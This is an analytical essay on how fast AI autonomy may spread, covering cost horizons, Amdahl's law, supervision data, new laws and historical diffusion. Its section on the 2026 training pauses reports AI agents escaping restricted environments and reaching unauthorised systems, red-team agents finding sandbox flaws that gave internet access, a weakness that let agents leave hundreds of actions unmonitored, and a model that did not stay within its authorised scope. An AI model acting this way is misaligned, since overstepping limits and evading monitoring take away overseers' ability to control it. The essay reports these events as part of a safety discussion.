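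METR estimated the human work behind improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware in the shortest time. Volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR asked two of the most prolific volunteers how long they had spent on six of their improvements, and had a language model estimate the effort behind the others. From this, it estimated that each 1 percent gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

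METR then let six AI models spend up to about $10,000 each, including chip costs for experiments, on trying to beat the March 2026 record. It reran their solutions many times, because training times vary and a lucky run can look like progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real improvement, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The table shows the two best.

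| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed gain in speed | about 1% | about 1.5% |
| Share of the gain the contest's maintainer would accept | 50% | 60% |
| Horizon if a 1% gain costs people $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| Horizon if it costs people $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| Horizon if it costs people $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

The horizons depend so heavily on the assumed cost of human work that only their rough size is informative. The difference between people and Opus 4.8 is clearer at large budgets. At METR's central estimate, $10,000 of human work would produce a gain of about 4 percent, compared with at most 1.5 percent from Opus 4.8.

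Running a good agent twice wouldn't necessarily double the gain. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only certain kinds of improvement picks those quickly, leaving little for another run. The maintainer described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs", though GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data impressed him.

The results come from a single contest in which the agents worked alone, so they don't show how much the agents would have helped a human expert. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* also notes that METR didn't test the newer Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The agents spent 70 to 90 percent of their money on experiments, probably wastefully, but METR doubts that a more economical setup would have raised the maximum gain. Together with Redwood's result, this suggests that price rarely stops agents from doing work they're already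 capable of, and that spending more does little to extend what they can do.

### When AI speeds up only part of a job

A person still has to do whatever the agent can't. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI does 90 percent of it ten times as fast. Those nine hours shrink to 54 minutes, but the remaining hour of human work still takes an hour. The job now takes 1 hour and 54 minutes, so it gets done about 5.3 times as fast.

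If AI speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor *s*, the general formula is:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The table shows what it gives for different shares and speeds.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | 2× as fast | 10× | 100× | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
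| 99% | 2.0× | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

Once AI is fast, making it faster matters less than letting it do more of the job. Todd guessed that researchers could hand Claude Opus 4.6 less than half of their work, which should make them less than twice as productive. But he thought they could do better by switching to projects that need huge amounts of basic engineering, which the model does well.

Programmers' output fits the formula. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If coding makes up 36 percent of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changes, the formula gives 30 percent more releases. That share is plausible, but the match is weak evidence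 because the 180 percent is the top of a range and programmers may also have written more code for each release. The lag in downloads suggests a further bottleneck outside the firm, since users have only so much time for new software.

Anthropic's numbers are more extreme. Its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But if coding was only 30 percent of the job, as in the earlier example, the engineer is only about 1.4 times as productive. An eightfold increase in code would have given nearly the same result.

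### The growth economists' version

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the same idea to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first published in 2017. In their model, production consists of many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. A hospital with unlimited paperwork and no nurses can't treat anyone. In a simple version, AI can do 90 percent of the tasks:

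output = 1 / (0.9/*x* + 0.1/*y*)

Here *x* is the amount of the automated tasks done and *y* is the amount of the other tasks done, both relative to today. If AI raises *x* to 10 and *y* stays at 1, output grows 5.3-fold, as in the ten-hour job. Even if *x* grows without limit, output can't grow more than tenfold while *y* stays at 1.

The model also implies a problem for AI companies, because AI could do most of the economy's tasks but earn only a small part of total income. As automated tasks become cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on the tasks that are still scarce. In later work, Charles Jones calls these scarce tasks "weak links" and argues that they could hold back growth for a long time even if AI improves quickly.

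The usual reply is that workers would move to the bottleneck tasks. If AI did all the automated tasks at almost no cost, the nine tenths of workers who used to do them could move to the remaining tenth. Ten times as many people would then be doing those tasks, so *y* would rise to 10 and output to 100 times today's level. This assumes that the newcomers are as good as the people already there, which seems unlikely in jobs such as surgery. Moving workers also helps much less when AI is only ten times as productive as people. The best possible division of labour then raises output 6.8-fold, compared with 5.3-fold if nobody moves.

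Bottlenecks also become more rewarding to automate. In the original ten-hour job, halving the one hour that needed a person would have saved 5 percent of the total time. After AI has sped up the other nine hours, the same improvement saves 26 percent of the new total. Companies that have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing have a strong incentive to automate that hour next.

The whole process then accelerates at a rate that depends on how the human share of the work shrinks. The table starts with people doing half the work and assumes AI does its part instantly.

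| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share, if it halves every year | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Overall speed-up | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× | 32× | 64× |
| Human share, if it falls 10 points a year | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Overall speed-up | 2× | 2.5× | 3.3× | 5× | 10× | no limit |

Automating half of the remaining work every year produces ordinary exponential growth. If the automated share instead rises by the same number of percentage points each year, progress looks slower for four years, and then the calculation removes every limit in the fifth. That fifth-year figure is the least believable in the table, because the final tenth of the work is likely to include the tasks that are hardest to specify, hardest to check or tied to a physical place.

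## Checking the social limits: permission, liability and deliberate slowdowns

Even if an agent can do a whole job for less than a person would charge, its user, its developer or the law may require supervision. Unlike a chip shortage, this kind of limit can disappear as soon as people change their minds. It can also tighten suddenly, as it did in 2026 when AI companies stopped some of their own training.

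### Why people supervise capable agents

Suppose checking an agent's work costs $50 and always catches a failure. Checking is worth the money if the agent's chance of failing, multiplied by the average cost of a failure, is more than $50.

| Agent's success rate | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking pays if a failure costs more than | $100 | $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 |

If an AI system succeeds 99 percent of the time, a firm could stop checking reports that would cost $1,000 to redo, but it should still check payments of $20,000. Cutting the failure rate tenfold would let the firm stop supervising jobs with ten times as much at stake. Under Ord's half-life rule, that cut takes about 13 months if time horizons double every four months. Autonomy would therefore spread gradually from jobs where mistakes are cheap to jobs where they are expensive, even if nobody's attitude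 to AI changed.

The calculation requires the agent's failure rate, which a firm that has hardly used the agent doesn't know. Checking also costs more when only an expert can do it. If a lawyer charges $500 to check a contract, every threshold in the table rises tenfold, so the firm has to accept much larger unchecked risks or not use the agent for contracts.

Liability determines who pays when an AI system makes a mistake. Nobody can sue an AI model, so the loss falls on a person or a company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. One small-claims decision doesn't settle the law elsewhere, but it shows why firms are careful. A firm that has to pay in full for a $20,000 mistake will keep checking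 an AI system's work even if the system succeeds 99 percent of the time. If an insurer or the customers bore nine tenths of the loss, the firm would risk only $2,000 and have little reason to check.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed data on supervision come from Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which used two sources. The first is Claude Code sessions, which show whole tasks from start to finish but are nearly all programming. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending an email) made by agents that other companies had built on Claude. These calls cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't link them into whole tasks.

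In Claude Code, only the very longest stretches of unbroken work got longer, while almost every percentile below the 99th barely changed. Autonomy therefore grew in only a small minority of uses, which an average would have hidden.

Experienced users turn off manual approval about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of Claude's stretches of work, and more experienced users about 9 percent. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step. That seems likely, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who stay for hundreds of sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

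Approving every step also becomes impractical as jobs get longer. If an agent takes 300 actions and the user spends 10 seconds approving each one, that adds up to 50 minutes. In Anthropic's sample, people had some involvement in 87 percent of the tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones, which are the hardest to supervise.

A faster method is to require approval only for actions that can't be undone. Anthropic judged that 0.8 percent of the actions were irreversible, which would be two or three out of 300. Approving those would take less than half a minute, if the software recognises them in advance.

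Some of the restraint comes from the model. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). Anthropic trains Claude to stop and ask, but warns that it may not do so at the right moments.

Among Anthropic staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have intervened less because the agent's successes led them to trust it more, or because it made fewer mistakes that needed correcting.

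Claude did the classifying for this study, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 87 and 67 percent are upper limits. On the other hand, Anthropic can't see whether a customer reviews an agent's work afterwards. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering and no other field made up more than a few percent, so the results are weak evidence of how hospitals or banks will behave.

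Programmers' habits could change quickly because they get so much practice. According to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### What the law requires

Laws can keep people supervising AI after they would have chosen to stop. None of the three requirements in the table applies yet.

| Requirement | Starts | What it limits |
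|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | December 2027 and August 2028 | Deployment in certain fields |
| California's rule on dismissals | July 2027 | One kind of decision by employers |
| Illinois's audits of AI developers | January 2028 | Neither capability nor deployment directly |

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening applicants for jobs or loans. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. The duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as machinery. An amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

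The first postponement moves the EU's start date from August 2026 to December 2027, a delay of 16 months. If horizons keep doubling every four months, models at the new date will manage tasks 16 times as long as models could at the original one.

California's SB 947 is narrower. From 1 July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to fire or discipline an employee must have a person corroborate the output, as The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains. The reviewer can use the information behind the output or other evidence, such as witness interviews. The employer can't use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system.

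*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the bill the first of its kind in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader version in 2025 that also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. He complained that it burdened businesses "using even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive. The new law sets a penalty of $500 per violation. Legislators removed a clause that would have let workers sue, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

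The law creates a bottleneck task because a person has to review each case, however good the software becomes. It doesn't change what AI is able to do, and an AI system may still collect the evidence and recommend a dismissal.

Illinois's new law regulates developers instead of employers. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must also publish a report on catastrophic risks by the time they deploy a new frontier model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, an independent auditor will check each year whether they comply with the framework requirements. Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor must get unredacted versions of the documents developers publish under the law.

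California and New York have similar laws but don't require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Fines in Illinois go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its October sales pace, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 20 minutes. The damage to a developer's reputation from a bad audit would probably hurt it more than the fines, but these requirements don't force a company to stop training or to keep a capable model off the market.

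### The pauses of 2026

AI companies imposed the most direct slowdowns on themselves, after their agents had escaped restricted environments and accessed systems they weren't supposed to touch. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The August dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and the Anthropic entry comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

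| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the last pause lasted 11 days. Even if all progress at OpenAI had stopped for those 11 days and for two weeks in August, a horizon that doubles every four months would be only about 13 percent shorter than without the pauses. Other research presumably continued, which reduces the loss, though moving staff to safety work would increase it.

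Frequent pauses would matter more. If a company stopped completely for two weeks in every two months, a doubling time of four months would lengthen to 5.2 months. Pauses this frequent are plausible, since the September pause began less than a month after OpenAI had restarted its largest run.

OpenAI itself decided to end the September pause, after 11 days. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, some of which gave them access to the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched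 everything that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a release doesn't necessarily slow the developer. For example, unreleased models raised METR's estimate for Anthropic.

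Amodei wanted an industry-wide slowdown. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the companies' pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposed it. At the end of September, the White House and the leading companies made an agreement that leaves the companies responsible for the safety of their own AI. The agreement is only "morally binding", a phrase quoted in TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026).

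### Opposition to data centres in Texas

Communities can also slow AI by refusing to host data centers. People in Texas have objected to their noise, light, water use and effect on energy bills, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to connect to the Texas power grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. It also suspended its first group study of large power users, a step towards connecting them. On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. His letter set no end date (Mondaq, 2026, *Texas Governor Directs A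 Halt On Data Center Permitting*).

Only the permits had resumed by 16 November, though many people heard that month that the freeze was over. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. FOX 7 Austin reported that ERCOT had completed its audit, but according to The National Law Review, ERCOT had finished only part of the information-gathering, and its reports are due on 10 December.

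The size of the freeze is easy to exaggerate because companies often apply for more capacity than they will build. In August, ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 requests totaling over 474 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's record demand. In September, ERCOT put 204 projects with 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects with 302 gigawatts from the study.

A long freeze in Texas would matter, because even 66 gigawatts is more than half of what Rystad Energy expects companies to build nationwide from 2027 to 2030. The freeze could well last longer, because Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until legislators pass stricter rules. But data centres that are already running can continue, and developers can move some projects to other states. According to the earlier calculation, even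 halving the yearly growth factor of training compute would lengthen a four-month doubling time to at most about five and a half months.

### The pressure to keep going

A company that pauses alone falls behind, though not by much at first. If two companies are level and one stops for a month, the other's horizon will be about 19 percent longer, assuming horizons double every four months. The competitor may win customers in the meantime, and if better models also speed up research, the gap could widen after the pause ends. Anthropic also needs growing revenue to pay for the computing it has committed to buy.

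This may be why Anthropic was advancing at about twice its old pace in the same weeks that Amodei was calling for a slowdown, a coincidence ETV Bharat points out. Competition also helps to explain why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's assessment. This secrecy may have slowed other developers a little, but companies that won't show each other what drives their progress will find it hard to verify an agreement to slow down.

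A slowdown in the United States alone would leave developers in China free to continue, so a government that cares most about staying ahead has a reason to refuse one. Security concerns also weaken rules on how AI is used. For instance, California's law on dismissals exempts some military, space and national-security work under federal rules or contracts.

### How strongly these limits bind

Someone who expects strong social limits can point out that a single refusal is enough to keep an agent from acting on its own. An agent can't approve loans by itself if the bank's lawyers object, however long its time horizon is. More capable agents can also do more damage, so people may restrict them more as they improve, as OpenAI did when it blocked internet access. Government-ordered pauses also lasted longer than the ones companies chose. The Texas permit freeze lasted eight weeks and the grid pause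 had lasted almost four months by late November, compared with 11 days for OpenAI's September pause.

However, the new laws are narrow and take effect late, and experienced programmers choose to stop approving each step an AI takes. The developers' safety commitments leave them a lot of discretion. METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, and the company's progress has continued.

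The evidence so far is consistent with social limits restricting how AI is used much more than what it can do. In medicine, lending or law, where mistakes are serious and someone is clearly liable, people could keep supervising agents for years after the agents are able to work alone. Researchers inside AI companies usually have no outside customer who could object and no licence to lose, so they can hand work to agents as soon as it saves them time. Autonomy will therefore probably grow fastest in AI research, where it can also do the most to speed up further progress.

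Rules can change quickly after a serious accident, though, and a compulsory halt would have a much larger effect than anything companies tried in 2026. If a government stopped all frontier training for six months, and progress stopped with it, horizons would be about a third as long as without the halt. A halt in one country would have less effect on the world's best models if developers elsewhere were close behind.

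## Comparing with past technological transitions

Once the law lets a firm leave an agent unsupervised, the firm still has to reorganise its work around the agent. Past transitions give some idea of how long that takes. Electricity, telephones and cars each took decades to spread, and later inventions such as mobile phones and the internet spread faster. People often argue from this that because AI is newer still, the move to highly autonomous AI may take years instead of decades.

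In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) describe AI's growth as "far exceeding the pace of traditional technological advancement". They add that no earlier technology could speed up its own development autonomously. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, writes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI "appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever".

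O'Neill and colleagues rely on measures of the models, such as training compute and METR's time horizon, while the AI Futures Project is describing how many people use them. Models can improve at record speed without people adopting them at record speed, and electricity is the standard example of how far adoption can lag behind improvements in a technology.

### Why factories took forty years to electrify

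In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the slow spread of electricity to explain why computers hadn't yet made the economy much more productive. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and power stations were running in New York and London by 1881. But David pointed out that in 1900 only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent.

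A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which turned a long shaft. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines, all at the same speed, as History News Network explains in an account of David's argument. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they used a smaller motor for each group of machines, and finally one for each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the whole change from 1880 to 1930.

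With a motor on every machine, an owner could build a lighter, single-storey factory, arrange the machines in the order the work required, and stop one without stopping the rest. Devine found that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same equipment and workers. But owners had to rebuild the factory to get most of that extra output.

Factory owners often had good reason to wait before switching from steam to electricity. Suppose an old steam factory costs $8 per item to run, and its owner has already paid for the building. A new electric factory would cost $5 per item to run, plus $4 per item to build. The owner does better to keep the old factory, because $8 is less than $9. A newcomer does better to choose electricity, because a new steam factory with the same building cost would come to $12 per item. In this example, electricity spreads only as fast as old factories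 wear out and new firms appear, even though everybody agrees it is better.

US manufacturing productivity rose sharply after the First World War, about four decades after the first power stations. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links the surge to the new kind of factory, but also credits new management methods and the economic conditions of the 1920s.

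Giving programmers an agent while keeping the old review and release process is a little like attaching an electric motor to a factory's old drive shaft. This may partly explain why AI has increased the amount of code they write far more than the number of products they release. The comparison also suggests looking for faster change at new companies, which have no old process to replace and can organise their work around agents from the start.

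### Adoption delays in 166 countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. In a 2008 draft, they had estimated an average of 47 years and a median of 35.

They inferred these dates from the shape of each country's growth curve. Use of a technology grows fastest soon after it arrives and then slows, so a steep curve suggests a recent arrival. The method gave plausible and precise estimates for 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data. It measures when a technology effectively arrived in a country, which can be long before most people there use it.

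The draft also supports the claim that newer technologies spread faster. The delay between a technology's invention and its arrival fell by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented, and this trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Comin and Hobijn noted that the trend "cannot go on forever".

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the data to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy, in 139 countries. It found an average delay of 41 years.

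| Technology | Invention date used | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Delays after invention have clearly shortened, but much of the recent improvement comes from digital technologies. Electric cars, for example, took more than twice as long as mobile phones and personal computers, although all three have the same invention date.

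Some of the difference also comes from the starting point used for each technology. Solar power is measured from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs and electric cars from a General Motors prototype, but 4G is measured from its commercial launch in Norway, after the research was finished. The 4G figures also include everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it.

A numerical estimate for AI requires extending one of these trends, and the result depends heavily on which one is chosen. The estimates below apply three of them to a technology invented in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

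| Trend | Predicted delay |
|---|---|
| 4.3 years shorter per decade, starting from electricity's 49 years | −11 years |
| Fink and colleagues' curve for all technologies | 8 years |
| Fink and colleagues' curve for technologies invented since 1990 | 1.6 years |

The straight line implies that countries will adopt the technology 11 years before it is invented, which is impossible. The curve for all technologies gives a plausible delay for the world as a whole. But when Fink and colleagues fit rich and poor countries separately, the curves imply a delay of 10 years in rich countries and 8 in poor ones, the reverse of what has nearly always happened. The curve for recent technologies is based on just three generations of mobile network, each of which replaced or extended the one before. History supports the claim that newer technologies tend to arrive sooner, but it is not enough to predict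 whether AI will take one year or ten.

These averages also cover the whole world, while the first highly autonomous systems will probably appear in a few rich countries. Those countries have usually adopted technologies decades before the global average. Early arrival doesn't guarantee heavy use, however. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that the gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries had narrowed, but the gap in how much they used each technology had widened.

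### Driverless cars

Cars are a closer precedent for autonomy, because engineers had to make them safe enough to drive without a person. The industry's scale runs from Level 0, with no automation, to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver can look away but has to take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no driver in certain areas or conditions, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

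In 1995, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a van that steered itself for 98 percent of the way while they worked the pedals. In 2004, no vehicle finished the US military research agency's desert race for driverless cars, but five finished the following year. Google started its own driverless car project in 2009. That project became Waymo, which opened a paid ride service with nobody behind the wheel to the public around Phoenix in October 2020.

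Driverless taxis therefore took 25 years to arrive after the cross-country trip, or 11 from the start of Google's project. They then spread quickly for a while. Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025, a doubling time of less than five months. But these rides were still a tiny share of all car journeys, and the service is Level 4, so it runs only in areas Waymo has prepared.

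The slow start matters for AI agents if its causes also apply to them. In Cotra and Narayanan's published conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra summed up two causes Narayanan had proposed: developers have to wait for their systems to meet real-world failures they can learn from, and people may not want to be the guinea pigs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of road testing could expand on the last.

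The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the delay came from how much data AI systems needed, and future systems may need much less.

Even if software learns to drive quickly, a company still has to show that its cars are safe. In the United States, there is roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven. To be 95 percent confident that a driverless fleet is no more dangerous than that, the company would need it to drive about 240 million miles, three times as far, without a death. A thousand cars that each drove 60,000 miles a year would take four years to cover that distance.

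The same rule applies to agents. A developer who wants to be 95 percent sure that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 jobs needs about 3,000 successes in a row. If a program can check the results and failures do no harm, the test could take one night. If each job is a patient's treatment or a company's annual accounts, it could take years. The experience with cars is therefore a much better guide to medicine than to programming.

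### AI's own transitions

AI has also had several transitions of its own, and the gaps between them seem to be shrinking, from 56 years to ten to three. Researchers founded the field at a workshop in 1956, and for decades many of its best-known systems followed rules people wrote by hand. Systems that learn from data took over after 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. ChatGPT made large language models famous in 2022, and agents such as Claude Code followed in 2025.

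This is weak evidence of acceleration, because other reasonable dates give a different pattern. Researchers built programs that learned to play draughts in the 1950s, and banks used neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s. We also remember recent events in more detail, and a historian in 2080 might treat chatbots and agents as a single step.

New methods can also take a long time to be adopted for important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

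The AI Futures Project thinks these are the wrong places to look, because professionals started using chatbots without waiting for institutions to buy them. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The samples differ, and "clinical decisions" covers much more than diagnosis, but people could use these figures to support opposite conclusions about how much AI has changed medicine.

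### What counts as the end of a transition

The length of a transition also depends on which event marks its end, as this table shows.

| | Electricity in US factories | Driverless taxis | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early working version | About 1880 | 1995 | 2020 (GPT-3) |
| On sale or open to the public | 1881 | 2020 | 2022 |
| Half of potential users | About 1920 | Not yet | 40% of US adults by August 2024 |
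| Clear rise in productivity | 1920s | Not yet | Not yet |

Electricity took about a year to go on sale and about 40 years to power half of factory machinery. People who call AI uniquely fast often compare the time AI took to reach its first product with the time an older technology took to reach its last stage.

A popular chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor call the comparison misleading because social networks are of little use until other people join, Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix charged a subscription for a small catalogue. They also note that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later, so its growth had slowed sharply once curious people had tried it. Growth has since picked up, and ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven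 worldwide.

American firms have moved more gradually. On the same Census question, the share that reported using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If adoption follows a logistic curve that ends at 100 percent, half of firms would use AI after another 40 months, and 90 percent after about nine years. If it rises in a straight line, half would use it after another 56 months. Either way, most of the transition would take years rather than decades, at least by this undemanding standard, which counts a firm that occasionally uses AI to write an advertisement the same as one that runs all its customer service with agents.

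The spread of AI looks less dramatic when measured by how much people use it. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which suggests that inconvenience was a large part of why so few people had used them.

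The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is a reasonable point about AI's influence. But neither hours nor the number of users is quite the right measure of autonomy, because neither measures how much work an AI system does without supervision. One employee who spends five minutes a day assigning work to agents could be responsible for more autonomous work than a hundred people who chat with a model all afternoon.

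### The "normal technology" view

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of electricity to argue that AI's effects will be large but slow. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen. In a set of slides, Narayanan uses programming as an example to illustrate the stages.

| Stage | Example | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
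| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model isn't yet a useful product |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

They expect users' habits to change slowly but fairly predictably. Institutions are harder to predict. They give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the cost of failing to modernise it is plain.

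In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor added that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people still have to find uses for it. They think this is why AI seems to be spreading faster than it is. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet at work or at a friend's house before they could afford it at home. Now everyone has access to each new tool at once and has to keep deciding whether to use it. They think removing the wait probably made adoption slightly faster, but made it feel dramatically faster.

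They have more recently studied the gap between models and products. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper they coauthored with others proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

Some readers took GPT-5's disappointing reception as support for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The two disagree, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep improving rapidly. For the same reason, they say a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't count against them. This is consistent, but it means that only data on adoption and its effects, not METR's chart, can test their view.

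When asked, they did make one near-term prediction, that the world in 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". So far this looks about right for most American firms, which don't report using AI. It looks less accurate for programming, since Anthropic's revenue, much of it from coding tools, has grown severalfold in a year.

### Why AI might spread faster

Unlike electricity, software needs no new factories. A lawyer can consult a model as she would a paralegal, without redesigning the office. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. The project concludes that the most aggressive users will set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users.

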